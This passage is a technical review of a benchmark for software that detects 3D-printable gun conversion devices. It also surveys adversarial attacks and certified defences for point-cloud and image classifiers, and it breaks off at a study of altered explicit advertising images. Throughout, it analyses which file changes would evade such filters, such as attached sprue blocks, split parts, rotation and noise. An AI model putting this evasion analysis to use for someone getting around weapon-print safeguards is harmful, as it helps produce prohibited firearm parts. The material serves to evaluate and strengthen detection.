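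The team gives no such counts for the two networks, and they can't be worked out from an AUC. PointNet's AUC of 0.9938 is consistent with a detector that raises no false alarms and misses 25 devices in 4,000. It is equally consistent with a detector that scores six permitted files above every device, and so can't catch any device without also blocking those six. A printer owner would find the first detector tolerable but the second a nuisance, because it would block around 6,000 permitted files per million.

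All the timings were measured on a MacBook Air. A tenth of a second is a negligible delay for a slicer on an ordinary computer, but the timings leave unanswered Weinberg's other objection, which was about printers whose own processors are much weaker.

### What 1,000 clean files can show

Suppose that a detector wrongly flags a share p of permitted files. The chance that it raises no false alarm in n independent files is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

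(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 1,000, the limit is about 0.3%. A detector that blocked three in every thousand lawful files would still produce no false alarms in the team's test about one time in 20. In the earlier example of a million files, a hundred of them prohibited, a filter with that rate would block about 3,000 lawful files. Even if it caught every prohibited file, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

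The team wants a false-alarm rate below 0.01% before deployment. By the same formula, demonstrating this would take about 30,000 permitted files with no false alarms, or about 47,000 with one. The team does not claim to have met the target. It says it would need datasets 10 to 100 times larger, which agrees with this calculation. It also says it already has the data and lacks only the computing power.

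That explanation is hard to accept for the false-positive rate, given the published timings. At 107 ms per file, the geometric signature could check 30,000 permitted files in about 54 minutes on the same laptop. Loading and cleaning the files might take longer than the check itself, and training the two networks on more data is a bigger job. But the signature compares files with stored fingerprints and needs little training, so it seems that its false-positive rate, the most useful missing number, could be measured within a day.

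A larger test would also need to include permitted files that resemble gun parts. The 3/n limit applies only to files drawn from the same mix as the test set, and the team does not say how many of its permitted files are lookalikes. Mechanical CAD parts are a better choice than scanned toys alone, but the critics worry most about lookalikes such as the door hinge and the tool housing described in 3D Printing Industry. Liu and colleagues found far higher error rates on lookalikes, although they were testing for broader categories of object.

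The 1,000 files may not be fully independent either. The team reports 4,400 permitted shapes after the adversaries' modifications. If the adversaries altered permitted models as well, some of the 1,000 could be versions of the same object, and the true limit would be higher than 0.3%.

### What 4,000 altered copies can show

Two misses in 4,000 is a false-negative rate of 0.05%, below the team's target of 0.1%. With so few misses, though, the true rate could be higher by chance. If the 4,000 were independent devices, the 95% upper limit would be about 0.16%, so the test would not establish that the true rate is below the target.

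They are not independent, since all of them derive from 28 designs. A detector that has trouble with one design will probably have trouble with many of its copies. Statisticians allow for such clustering with the formula

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of copies per design and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the results for copies of one design agree. Here m is about 143. If ρ were only 0.1, the 4,000 shapes would carry as much information as some 260 independent ones, and even a perfect score on 260 would leave a miss rate above 1% possible. At ρ = 1 the sample would amount to 28. The team could estimate ρ from its own results by reporting errors separately for each design.

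The team says it split the training and test data by shape and does not mention setting aside any whole design. Its stated assumptions suggest that it set none aside, since the detectors learn a catalogue of designs and recognise disguised versions of them, and a design outside the catalogue "will go undetected". If so, the test set contains new disguises of familiar devices. C3PO's test had the same structure, which was a weakness because C3PO was meant to recognise guns in general. For a filter that works from a list of known items, testing on altered copies is reasonable.

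The team did not test whether the two networks could recognise a design left out of their training. It could do so by training each network on 27 designs, testing it on the 28th, and repeating this for every design. All 28 devices do the same job on the same make of pistol, so the networks might well recognise one they had never seen. The team states flatly that they would not, but that is also an assumption, and a pessimistic one.

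### Changes outside the test

The named adversaries cover pose, re-encoding and surface noise, three of the eight families of change. In all three, the altered file still contains essentially the same surface as the original. The Laplace–Beltrami spectrum tolerates such changes by construction, so a near-perfect score confirms that the program behaves as expected from the mathematics. That is useful to know, especially for the invalid geometry, which a carelessly written program could easily mishandle.

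The team lists its adversaries after the words "for example", so there may be others. It doesn't mention adding printable material or dividing the model. Appended invalid geometry adds data to the file but no material to the printed object.

The detector compares each connected piece of a model with its catalogue, so it should find a known device on a build plate among unrelated objects, provided that they don't touch it. A sprue belongs to the same connected piece as the part, so the spectrum describes the two together. Splitting a part leaves each file with a surface that ends where the original did not. How far either change would lower the score depends on the margin between devices and permitted files. The near-perfect separation suggests that the threshold could perhaps be loosened somewhat, but the team has not published the distribution of scores, so nobody else can tell by how much.

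None of the adversaries described is adaptive. The noise, for example, is random. Noise of the same size would be a much harder test if an attacker had optimised it against a particular network.

The team considers a brand-new design "the most likely real-world evasion" but gives no evidence for that ranking. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, an evader picks the easiest change that works, and designing a new working device takes skill and trial prints. The benchmark does not test whether this is easier than the alternatives. For new designs, the team suggests methods that assess whether a shape could function as a conversion device, instead of whether it resembles a known one, but it has not built or tested such a method.

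### Whether more data would be enough

The team expects its methods to work on other regulated parts and says that extending them mostly requires adding data. This is plausible for designs with a distinctive form, since nothing in the four methods is specific to conversion devices. It is less convincing for parts shaped like ordinary hardware, such as a length of tube.

A longer catalogue also creates more chances of a false match. Suppose an average harmless file has a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally matching any given design. If these matches are independent, the false-positive rate is about 0.003% with 28 designs, well within the target, and about 1% with 10,000 designs, a hundred times the target. The true increase would be smaller because many catalogued designs are near-copies of one another, so their false matches would overlap. Still, a good result with 28 designs may not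 hold for a catalogue large enough for a state-wide filter, and each increase in size would need its own test on permitted files.

No replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026, and public comment since the summer has been more about the laws than the benchmark. In *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws*, Stevenson (2026) grants that software could detect specific geometries but calls effective blocking "basically impossible" because people would find ways around it. The Columbia results support his point about detecting specific geometries, but they mostly do not test his main claim that effective blocking is impossible.

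Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, told The Verge in August (*The cat-and-mouse game over 3D-printed guns has begun*) that he had a tool for defeating hash matching, and that a gun detector built by his own team had a false-positive rate of 30%. Wilson opposes the New York law and benefits from a bad result. His detector also had to recognise guns and gun parts in general, a much broader task than matching 28 designs. The task and the choice of permitted files therefore probably explain much of the difference between 30% and zero. Solomon Diamond, the Dartmouth engineer, told The Verge that the tool would probably get past a hash check, but he did not think this made hash matching useless as a policy, since some users would not bother to alter a file.

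An independent test on the same data would require the team to share its 28 designs, which are files for making the parts that the filter is meant to stop. The team ran everything on one personal laptop to avoid copying the designs to a shared server, and it says the field still lacks a safe way to share such data. If the team released its stored fingerprints and the code that compares them, outsiders could check the false-positive rate without seeing any device file. Critics could then run their own hinges and brackets through the detector, but an evader could also test disguises against it in private.

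## Attacks and defences for classifiers of 3D shapes

Since 2018, researchers have studied attacks optimised against a particular detector, using chairs, aeroplanes, bottles and other ordinary objects. The Columbia team describes no such attacks. Most studies use ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 CAD models in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers usually sample 1,024 or 2,048 points from each model, centre the points and scale them to fit a ball of radius 1. The main targets are PointNet and two later networks, PointNet++ and DGCNN, which also take account of each point's neighbours.

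The results from 2018 to 2022 come from networks of that period, so they are better evidence of which changes cause errors than of how well a detector built in 2026 would perform.

### Moved and added points

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, attacked a PointNet to which they had full access. They searched for a changed cloud x′ that minimised

f(x′) + λD(x, x′),

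where f falls to zero once the network gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants, D measures the size of the change, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The attacks on PointNet used 25 test objects from each of the ten largest categories. The aim was to have each object classified as each of the other nine categories in turn, which made 2,250 attacks. Moving the existing points worked every time. The average total change was 0.30, a typical shift of about 0.0095 per point, or roughly 1 mm on an object 20 cm across. Adding scattered points also worked every time, with an average of 51 or 88 new points depending on the distance measure used.

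A third version is closer to a sprue, because it left the object unchanged and added one, two or three compact clusters of 32 points nearby. One cluster succeeded in 78.8% of attacks, two in 98.2% and three in 99.3%. A single cluster had to be large, about a quarter as wide as the sphere enclosing the whole object. Clusters shaped like small aeroplanes succeeded less often, in 54.6% of attacks with one and 97.3% with three.

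These clusters could hover beside the object, and Xiang and colleagues compare the aeroplanes to small drones, but a printed sprue has to touch the part. The team also chose the exact points that the network received, while a filter in a slicer would sample its own points from the mesh. They concede that they don't know how anyone would add scattered points to a real object.

The attacks also depended heavily on access to the network. The team tested the altered clouds on other networks, counting any wrong answer as a success. The moved points fooled PointNet++ 3.9% of the time and DGCNN 1.9%, while three clusters fooled them 8.9% and 16.9% of the time. The same clusters fooled a second PointNet, trained from different starting values, 48.3% of the time. Keeping a filter's network secret would therefore help, though less if the filter used a well-known design. Secrecy would also be hard to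 maintain for a filter installed on every printer.

### Removed points

Xiang and colleagues did not let their attacker remove points, but Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) removed them in *PointCloud Saliency Maps* to find out which ones a network relies on. A point is either present or absent, so its removal cannot be optimised through small changes. They instead calculated how the network's error would grow if a point moved towards the middle of the object, where it would reveal almost nothing about the shape. They deleted the five most important points, recalculated, and repeated.

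Deleting 200 of 1,024 points this way cut PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3%, compared with 87.7% when 200 points were deleted at random. The same attack cut PointNet++ to 58.5% and DGCNN to 64.2%. With 600 points deleted, PointNet still scored over 80% if the points were random, but close to zero if they were chosen this way.

The points chosen for deletion formed clumps that often made up a whole component, such as the base of a lamp, whereas random deletion thins the cloud evenly and leaves the outline visible. Of the early attacks, this one comes closest to presenting a network with a split or unfinished object. It shows that removing only a fifth of an object's points can stop a network from recognising it, if those points are carefully chosen.

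Zheng and colleagues note that people also misidentified some of the remaining shapes. In most research on adversarial examples, this would count against the attack, because the object has really changed. It matters less for a split, since the user can put the base back on the lamp.

### Rotation

Rotating an object does not change its shape, yet rotation defeated these networks more easily than anything else. In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested four networks trained only on objects turned about the vertical axis. An isometry is a change that preserves all distances, such as a rotation or a mirror image. Their attack used only the network's answers. It tried different rotations, recorded whether the network failed on each, and used the results to find the ranges of angles that worked most often.

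On the ModelNet40 objects that the networks had classified correctly, a single try succeeded 79.6% to 92.7% of the time, and allowing up to ten tries raised this to between 95.7% and 98.3%. Results on a second collection, ShapeNet Part, were similar. The networks had never trained on a chair lying on its side, so their failure at large angles is unsurprising, and smaller angles are more informative. The figures below are for PointNet, with up to 100 tries per object.

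| Largest turn about each axis | Success, rotation alone | Success, rotation plus optimised stretching |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% |
| 5.6° | 18.0% | 98.2% |
| 2.8° | 5.5% | 95.5% |

The paper's abstract reports a success rate of over 95% within an "imperceptible" range of rotation, but nearly all of that success came from stretching. Zhao and colleagues measured the distortion by the largest change in squared length in any direction, which averaged 0.29 in the last row. That allows some lengths to grow by 13% or shrink by 16%. A stretched chair is still a chair, but much of this attack is not use-preserving for parts that must fit something else. For example, a wall bracket whose holes are 13% further apart no longer fits the wall.

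D2 and Columbia's geometric signature ignore rotation by construction, so this attack cannot work on them. Network designers can get a similar effect by turning every object to a standard pose before classifying it, for instance by lining up its longest direction with a fixed axis. They can also feed the network measurements that rotation does not change, such as distances and angles, instead of coordinates. Zhao and colleagues warn that such designs tend to be more complex, slower or less accurate. A standard pose is also vulnerable to sprues, because the program works out the axes from the whole shape and an attached block can tilt them.

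Training on rotated examples is simpler, but the reported loss of accuracy varies. When Zhao and colleagues rotated every training example at random, PointNet's average accuracy fell to 69.5%. Rotating only 10% to 30% of the examples kept accuracy near 90%, but the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. In *3DeformRS*, Pérez, Pérez and colleagues (2022) found that training with rotations about all three axes barely changed accuracy, by −0.3% for PointNet++ and +0.8% for DGCNN. The two teams trained different networks and may have used different ranges of angles, so the loss probably depends on these choices.

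### From points to printed objects

An attack that moves points one by one may leave points that don't fit any printable surface. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) notes that a defender might undo such an attack by sampling new points from the surface. Its attack therefore moves points perpendicular to the surface, so that together the changes deform it. To test this, the researchers rebuilt a mesh from the altered points and sampled new points from it. They also 3D-printed the mesh, scanned the printed object and classified the scan. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) also pursued attacks on real objects.

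What an evasive change must survive depends on where the filter runs. A filter in the slicer checks the mesh before printing, so the change only has to survive fresh sampling from the mesh. A camera inside the printer records the printed plastic, with its layer lines and small errors. A disguise that disappears in printing would fail against the camera but could still get past the filter in the slicer.

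Researchers are still refining attacks on individual points. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) gives some points more weight than others, adjusts the size of each step and divides the cloud into random subsets. It builds partly on SymAttack, a 2024 method that uses an object's symmetry to make changes imperceptible.

### Cleaning the shape before classifying it

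The early defences tried to remove the attacker's changes and then classify what was left. DUP-Net discards points that are unusually far from their neighbours, then uses a second network to fill in the point cloud. This is a sensible response to stray points near an object such as a bottle.

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) reports that DUP-Net kept 76.1% accuracy on ModelNet40 after one attack deleted 50 points, and 57.7% after it deleted 150. It also reports that Ma and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack with a high success rate against DUP-Net, and that more advanced attacks have often broken defences of this kind. Such attacks can succeed because an attacker who knows the cleaning rule can include it in the optimisation and choose changes that the rule leaves in place.

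IF-Defense rebuilds the surface of a suspicious point cloud. It first fits an implicit function to the cloud. This function takes any position in space and returns a number showing whether that position is inside or outside the object, and the surface lies where the number crosses a fixed value. IF-Defense then moves the points onto this surface, which removes small irregularities.

Purification with a diffusion model uses a network trained to remove noise from point clouds. The defender first adds random noise to mask the attacker's adjustments. The network removes the noise in many small steps, and the classifier then labels the result. The added noise must be strong enough to disrupt the attack without erasing the details that distinguish one object from another. Losing detail may be acceptable for telling a chair from an aeroplane, but it would be a serious problem for a filter that has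 to tell a gun component from part of a door hinge.

All of these methods rely on the disguise being small or irregular. A block attached to a bracket has a smooth surface with evenly spaced points, so an outlier test will keep it, and a program that rebuilds the surface will rebuild the block too. Noise strong enough to destroy the block would also destroy the bracket.

Adversarial training changes the classifier rather than the input. Daniel Liu, Yu and Su extended it from images to point clouds. Zhao and colleagues expected it to need much more computing power against their combination of rotation and stretching, and did not try it.

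### A vote among small samples

PointGuard comes with a proof, so no later attack can overturn its guarantee. Its method has four steps:

1. Start with the object's n points and pick k of them at random.
2. Classify those k points as if they were the whole object.
3. Repeat this many times, with a new random selection each time.
4. Return the answer with the most votes.

An attacker who has altered r points can influence only the subsamples that contain at least one of them. The chance that a subsample avoids them all is

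q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. With 16 points drawn from 1,000, a subsample avoids 10 altered points about 85% of the time. It avoids 100 altered points only about 18% of the time.

The proof follows from a worst case. Let p₁ be the share of votes for the winning answer before the attack, and p₂ the share for the runner-up. At most a share 1 − q of the votes can change. If all of them moved from the winner to the runner-up, the winner would stay ahead only if

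p₁ − p₂ > 2(1 − q).

When a classifier takes a vote over random 16-point subsamples of a 1,000-point shape, the winning class needs a lead of about 30 percentage points to be safe against 10 altered points, which is realistic. Against 100 altered points, it would need a lead of 163 percentage points, which is impossible. Even a unanimous vote is safe only while the chance that a subsample contains no altered points exceeds a half, which allows no more than 42 altered points.

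Liu, Jia and Gong tested the method on ModelNet40 with 2,048 points per object, 16 points per subsample and 10,000 subsamples. They proved that 69.7% of the test objects would get the right label even if an attacker moved any 30 points anywhere. An undefended PointNet had 0% accuracy under an actual attack of that size. Ordinary randomized smoothing, which adds noise to every point, could guarantee the right label for 0% of the objects.

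PointGuard's guarantee for deleted points is also strong. With 150 points deleted, it guaranteed 53.5% accuracy, only about four percentage points below what DUP-Net achieved against one attack.

Because 10,000 subsamples are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, the guarantee for each object holds with 99.99% confidence rather than certainty. *PointCert* (2023) offers a deterministic guarantee.

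### Applying the guarantee to sprues and splits

The bracket from the D2 example has a block that makes up 30% of the combined surface, so if the detector samples 1,000 points, about 300 will lie on the block. A subsample of 16 points avoids the block only about 0.3% of the time, so PointGuard can guarantee nothing. Smaller subsamples avoid it more often, but the guarantee needs q to exceed a half, and even a subsample of two points avoids the block only 49% of the time. The subsamples would have to contain one point each, which is too few for any network to recognise a bracket.

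A detector could instead keep all 1,000 points on the bracket and treat those on the block as extra. PointGuard's separate formula for added points gives nearly the same limit. With 16-point subsamples and a unanimous vote, the extra points can be at most about 4.4% of the original number.

Centring and scaling, the usual preparation of the data, make the problem worse. An added block moves the object's centre and may increase its length, so these steps give every original point new coordinates. For the purposes of the proof, the attacker has then altered all the points. A filter could skip the scaling, because the slicer has the real size of the print, but it would still need a reference position that an added block does not move.

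It is easier to guarantee a classification against the removal of material, because deleting points eliminates some of the old subsamples but creates no new ones. The condition therefore relaxes to p₁ − p₂ > 1 − q. Under the statistical settings that Liu, Jia and Gong used, 10,000 unanimous votes would guarantee the classification against the removal of up to about 31% of the points. Cutting the bracket into two equal pieces removes half of the points from each file, which is more than this limit. A program that centres and scales each piece separately would also move the remaining points.

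Even without a guarantee, the network might well give the right answer despite a sprue, because on average 11 of the 16 points in each subsample would still lie on the bracket. The proof allows the attacker to place every altered point independently, but a solid block offers much less freedom. A proof that took this into account might cover larger additions. Until someone produces one, testing a detector on objects with blocks attached would be more useful than quoting its certificate.

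In a gun filter, small subsamples are also unlikely to capture the details that separate a prohibited part from a lawful one of similar size and form, although sixteen points may be enough to tell a chair from an aeroplane, which have very different outlines. Liu, Jia and Gong found that smaller subsamples lower accuracy on unaltered objects even among the ordinary categories of ModelNet40.

### Certificates for turning and twisting

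Randomized smoothing works much better when the noise matches the expected change. To protect against rotation, the system turns the object by many random angles and takes a vote, instead of moving each point separately. Suppose the angles are spread evenly between −λ and +λ. If an attacker first turns the object by δ, the range of angles shifts, and a share δ/2λ of it is new. In the worst case, the winner loses that share of the votes and the runner-up gains it. The winner stays ahead as long as

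p₁ − δ/2λ > p₂ + δ/2λ, or δ < λ(p₁ − p₂).

With λ = 20° and votes of 90% and 5%, the answer is safe for any turn of less than 17°.

Pérez and colleagues applied this idea to rotation, shearing, twisting and tapering. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) covered the same changes and some combinations of them. The table gives the certified accuracy from *TPC* for a PointNet that reads 64 points, meaning the share of ModelNet40 test objects that it provably classifies correctly throughout the stated range. Each result holds with 99.9% confidence.

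| Change | Range | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Turn about one fixed axis | Any angle | 81.3% |
| Turn about any axis | Up to 5° | 78.5% |
| Turn about any axis | Up to 15° | 55.5% |
| Twist along one axis | Up to 20° | 83.8% |
| Twist along one axis | Up to 180° | 64.3% |
| Taper | Width changes by up to half at the ends | 66.0% |

An earlier method by Lorenz and colleagues certified only 20.3% for the 20° twist. Unlike the newer methods, it also got worse as the number of points grew.

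The two teams' results for a 3° turn with 1,024 points are closer than they look. Pérez and colleagues report 100%, against 37.1% for the earlier method, but count only objects that the network originally classified correctly. Chu and colleagues report 90.5%, against 32.3% for the same earlier method, and count all test objects. Judging by the earlier method's two figures, the network used by Pérez and colleagues classified about 87% of the objects correctly. Their 100% therefore becomes about 87% of all test objects, close to the result of Chu and colleagues, who trained their own network for the task.

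The range of deformation against which a classifier can be certified depends as much on its training as on the method of proof. Pérez and colleagues could certify PointNet against an average rotation of about 151° on ModelNet40, where it had trained on objects rotated about one axis. On ScanObjectNN, where it had trained without rotations, the average fell to about 17°. The datasets also differ in other ways, but separate experiments with PointNet++ and DGCNN confirmed that training on a deformation increases its certified range.

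The results on twisting and tapering are the most useful for a filter, because these changes alter the distances that D2 counts. Neither team certified an ordinary bend, such as one arm of a bracket leaning outwards, but twisting and tapering are the closest changes they tested. The ranges are wide by mechanical standards, since a bracket twisted by 20° would probably be useless. A detector for parts with tight tolerances may therefore need to withstand only small deformations, some of which certificates already cover well.

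Sprues and splits fall outside this work altogether. Chu and colleagues define their transformations as changes that move points without adding or removing any.

### Recognising part of a shape

To deal with splits and sprues, a detector has to recognise an object that is incomplete or part of something larger. Scans of real objects give some idea of how hard incompleteness is. ScanObjectNN consists of 2,902 scans in 15 categories, and the scans often lack parts of the object that were hidden from the camera. In tests by Pérez and colleagues, PointNet scored 71.4% on ScanObjectNN and 85.9% on ModelNet40, while CurveNet, a newer network, scored 81.5% and 93.8%. Both networks did worse on the scans even though they had fewer categories to choose from and had trained on scans of the same kind. Some of the loss may come from the smaller training set and from errors in the scans.

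Part segmentation is closer to the problem of a sprue, because the network labels every point with the part it belongs to instead of giving one answer for the whole object. Chu and colleagues tested this on ShapeNet, using 16,681 meshes in 16 categories with 50 kinds of part. They could guarantee the correct label for 87.8% of points under rotations of up to 5° about one axis, and for 70.8% under any rotation about that axis.

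A gun filter could use the same technique to label points as belonging to a prohibited part or to something else. Attaching a block would then add points labelled "something else" without necessarily changing the labels on the part. But a segmentation network also uses the shape of the whole object, learning what a chair leg looks like on a chair, so a large foreign block might mislead it. The published test contained no such blocks, so it is little evidence of whether the labels would stay accurate.

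Partial matching avoids some of this dependence by comparing local descriptors. The program finds places on the new object that resemble places on a catalogued item. It then looks for a single rotation and shift that brings many of these pairs together, and measures how much of the item's surface has a counterpart in the new object. The score is

coverage = matched area of the catalogued item / total area of the catalogued item.

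If the block touches the 140 cm² bracket over an area of 6 cm², the other 134 cm² can still match, and coverage is about 96%. The size of the block doesn't affect the score, although it would have changed more than half of D2's measurements. Cutting the bracket into two equal pieces limits each piece's coverage to 50%. A threshold of 90% would catch the bracket with the block but miss both halves. Lowering the threshold below 50% would catch the halves, but also many lawful brackets that share one flat plate with the catalogued design.

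Partial matching is thus better suited to sprues than to splits. It could still make a record of past jobs easier to use if the filter noted which area of a catalogued item each new file matches and added up the coverage over time. This takes one comparison per file for each catalogued item, instead of one for every pair of stored pieces. But common shapes such as flat plates would gradually raise the recorded coverage of items that nobody was making.

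## Rotated, cropped and covered images

Photograph classifiers are as sensitive to rotation as PointNet is. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* on two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger pictures in 1,000 categories). They let an attacker rotate a picture by up to 30° either way and shift it by up to roughly a tenth of its size in each direction. These limits were meant to keep the picture looking much the same to a person.

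The attacker therefore chooses an angle, a sideways shift and a vertical shift. The team tried 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 combinations, and counted a picture as correctly classified only if the network got all 775 right. The table compares this worst case with a single random change.

| Collection and training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
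| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random turns and shifts in training | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten in training | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random turns and shifts in training | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten in training | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Adding randomly turned and shifted pictures to the training data, called augmentation, seems to protect a CIFAR-10 network against random changes, but the network still fails on four pictures in ten against the worst change. On ImageNet, augmentation barely improved the worst case and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten percentage points. The gap between random and worst-case results suggests how much adaptive attacks could matter for the two neural networks in Columbia's gun-part benchmark.

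Turning or shifting a picture also pushes some of it out of the frame, so the network might be failing because part of the object is missing. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing each picture on a larger black canvas, so nothing was cut off, and training new networks on the enlarged pictures. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so cropping is not the main cause.

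Training against small changes to individual pixels didn't help much either, so a filter that withstands such changes may still fail on a rotated picture. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way had a worst-case accuracy of 6.0%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained this way scored 1.2% in the worst case, compared with 26.0% for a standard network.

All of these figures count any wrong label as an error, including one kind of dog mistaken for another. A filter has only two possible outputs, so many such confusions would not change its result. The figures show that rotation causes a network to mislabel images, but they can't be converted into a miss rate for a filter.

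### Searching every turn

Each ImageNet picture, as the team prepared it, has 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. Nobody can try every combination of changes to that many numbers, so attacks on individual pixels follow the network's gradient, which measures how its error changes with each pixel. An attacker who varies only three numbers can try a whole grid of settings and needs only the network's answers.

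Following the gradient works poorly here because the network's error rises and falls many times as a picture turns, so a search that always moves uphill gets stuck on a low peak. Engstrom and colleagues' gradient attack left the standard CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy, while ten random tries cut it to 20.1%. If every picture had failed under the same share of changes, about 39%, ten tries would have left less than 1% of them correctly classified. So some pictures fail under many of the changes, while others withstand most of them.

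Defenders can search the same small family, for example during training. They generate ten random versions of each picture and train the network on the one it handles worst. This method, listed as "worst of ten" in the table, made training about six times slower.

A filter can also search when a picture arrives. If s is its ordinary score and G the grid of turns and shifts, it can use

s′(x) = the largest value of s(T(x)) over all T in G.

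If someone tilts a prohibited picture by 17° and the filter tries rotations in steps of 2°, one of the filter's copies will be within a degree of upright. That copy should score about as high as the original, apart from the effect of any corners the tilt cut off. But scoring 775 copies takes 775 times the computing and adds false alarms, as scoring a 3D model region by region does. The threshold would probably have to rise, although errors on copies of one picture are far from independent.

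Engstrom and colleagues tested a method that needs less computation: the network labels a few randomly turned and shifted copies of a picture and takes the most common label. This raised the standard ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy from 31% to 40%. Combining this voting with worst-of-ten training gave the best results, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. These are large gains for such simple methods, but the ImageNet network still failed on 44% of pictures under some small turn or shift.

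### Unfamiliar viewpoints

Anyone can reverse the rotation of a photograph, which removes at most its corners. But if someone rotates the object before photographing it, the image shows different surfaces, and the defender can't recover the ones not shown.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 detailed 3D models of vehicles and street objects in random positions and orientations, then tested Inception-v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, on the images. It classified the objects correctly 83% of the time from ordinary viewpoints, but its median accuracy over all the random poses was 3.09%.

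The second figure understates how well the classifier recognises turned objects, because many of the random positions were far from the camera, where an object fills little of the picture. Correct answers were concentrated among the closer positions. Orientation also mattered. Turning an object by about 8° to 10° around a single axis sometimes caused an error, and the classifier did much better on ball-like objects, which look similar from every side.

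Different networks failed on the same views. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet and 99.4% fooled ResNet-50, two other networks trained on ImageNet. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection, failed on 75.5%. Keeping a network secret therefore gives much less protection against odd viewpoints than against the optimised point clouds of Xiang and colleagues, few of which fooled a network of a different design. The networks probably share these failures because their training sets contain few images from odd viewpoints. People seldom photograph a school bus from underneath, for example.

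Alcorn and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the misclassified poses to the training pictures. The retrained network did not do well on other objects of the same classes, although the 30 object models used may have been too few. A filter in a slicer can render a 3D model from any side, as Columbia's multi-view network does, but a filter for photographs has only the view that the photographer chose.

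### Proofs for a range of angles

A search over 775 settings cannot prove anything about the angles between them. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, covers every angle in a range. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes its two steps. DeepG first computes limits that contain every image the permitted rotations could produce. A second program, DeepPoly, then checks whether any image within those limits could get a different label. If none could, the label is proved to stay the same across the whole range.

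The limits also allow images that no rotation would produce. For example, two neighbouring pixels at the edge of a mug may be bright and dark at some angles and the reverse at others, but limits set separately for each pixel also allow both to be bright at once. If the network mislabels one of these impossible images, the proof fails even if every real rotation is safe. A wider range of angles allows more of these images. Dividing the range into small steps and proving each one separately allows fewer, but takes longer.

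Much of the later work has made the limits tighter and the calculation faster. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) compared its tool with DeepG on 100 handwritten digits and reported limits about 40% narrower, in 0.2 seconds per image instead of 2. The speeds are not quite comparable, because the newer tool ran on a graphics processor and DeepG on ordinary processors. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), by Yang, Laurel and colleagues, reported that earlier verifiers were too slow to use in training. It described a verifier 60 to 42,600 times faster, which made it possible to train networks whose robustness can be proved. The latest work, *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, comes from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. It is meant for safety-critical systems that must tolerate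 the small turns and shifts of normal operation, rather than ones an attacker has chosen to cause a failure.

*TSS* (2020) applies randomized smoothing to pictures. Like the certificates for turned and twisted 3D shapes, it uses random changes of the same kind as the attacker's. Blurring suits this method because a Gaussian blur of variance α followed by one of variance β has the same effect as a single blur of variance α + β. Rotation is harder to handle because the program has to estimate new pixel values between the old ones after each turn. Turning a picture by 10° and then by 5° therefore gives a slightly different result from turning it once by 15°, and the proof has to allow for that difference. The proof also holds only with a stated level of confidence, whereas DeepG's is certain.

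Neither kind of proof can make a fragile network robust. A certificate covers every angle in its range, so it can't be given to a picture that a search has already shown to be misclassified at one of those angles. Engstrom and colleagues' search over angles alone therefore gives an upper limit on the share of test pictures that any method could certify as correctly labelled. For rotations of up to 30°, that limit was 45% for their standard ImageNet network and 25% for their standard CIFAR-10 network. Worst-of-ten training raised the limits to 61% for ImageNet and 82% for CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Voting changes the classifier itself, so a smoothed network has its own limit.

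Larger networks seem to be harder to fool to begin with. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, searched for the most damaging combination of rotation, scaling and similar changes. The search took a few seconds per image for a network of ordinary size. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, those with more parameters were more robust, and adding layers helped more than widening them.

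A certificate for rotation does not apply to a sticker placed over part of the picture. The sticker is easy to describe to a verifier, because the pixels under it can take any value and the rest stay fixed. The proof is harder because the visible pixels alone must determine the label, and it has to be repeated for every place where the sticker might go. A square sticker 50 pixels wide can sit in 30,625 positions on a picture 224 pixels wide. If it hides the only feature that made the picture prohibited, no classifier can identify the picture as prohibited from the pixels that remain.

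### What advertisers did to their pictures

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied how people get pictures past filters in practice. They collected 4,042,698 images in 2018 from two Chinese platforms that ban explicit content, the forum site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. These included 4,353 adult pictures that advertisers had altered, about one in 930. Most promoted sexual products, and some advertised gambling or drugs.

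The team sorted the alterations into seven classes. An image can belong to several.

| Class of alteration | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
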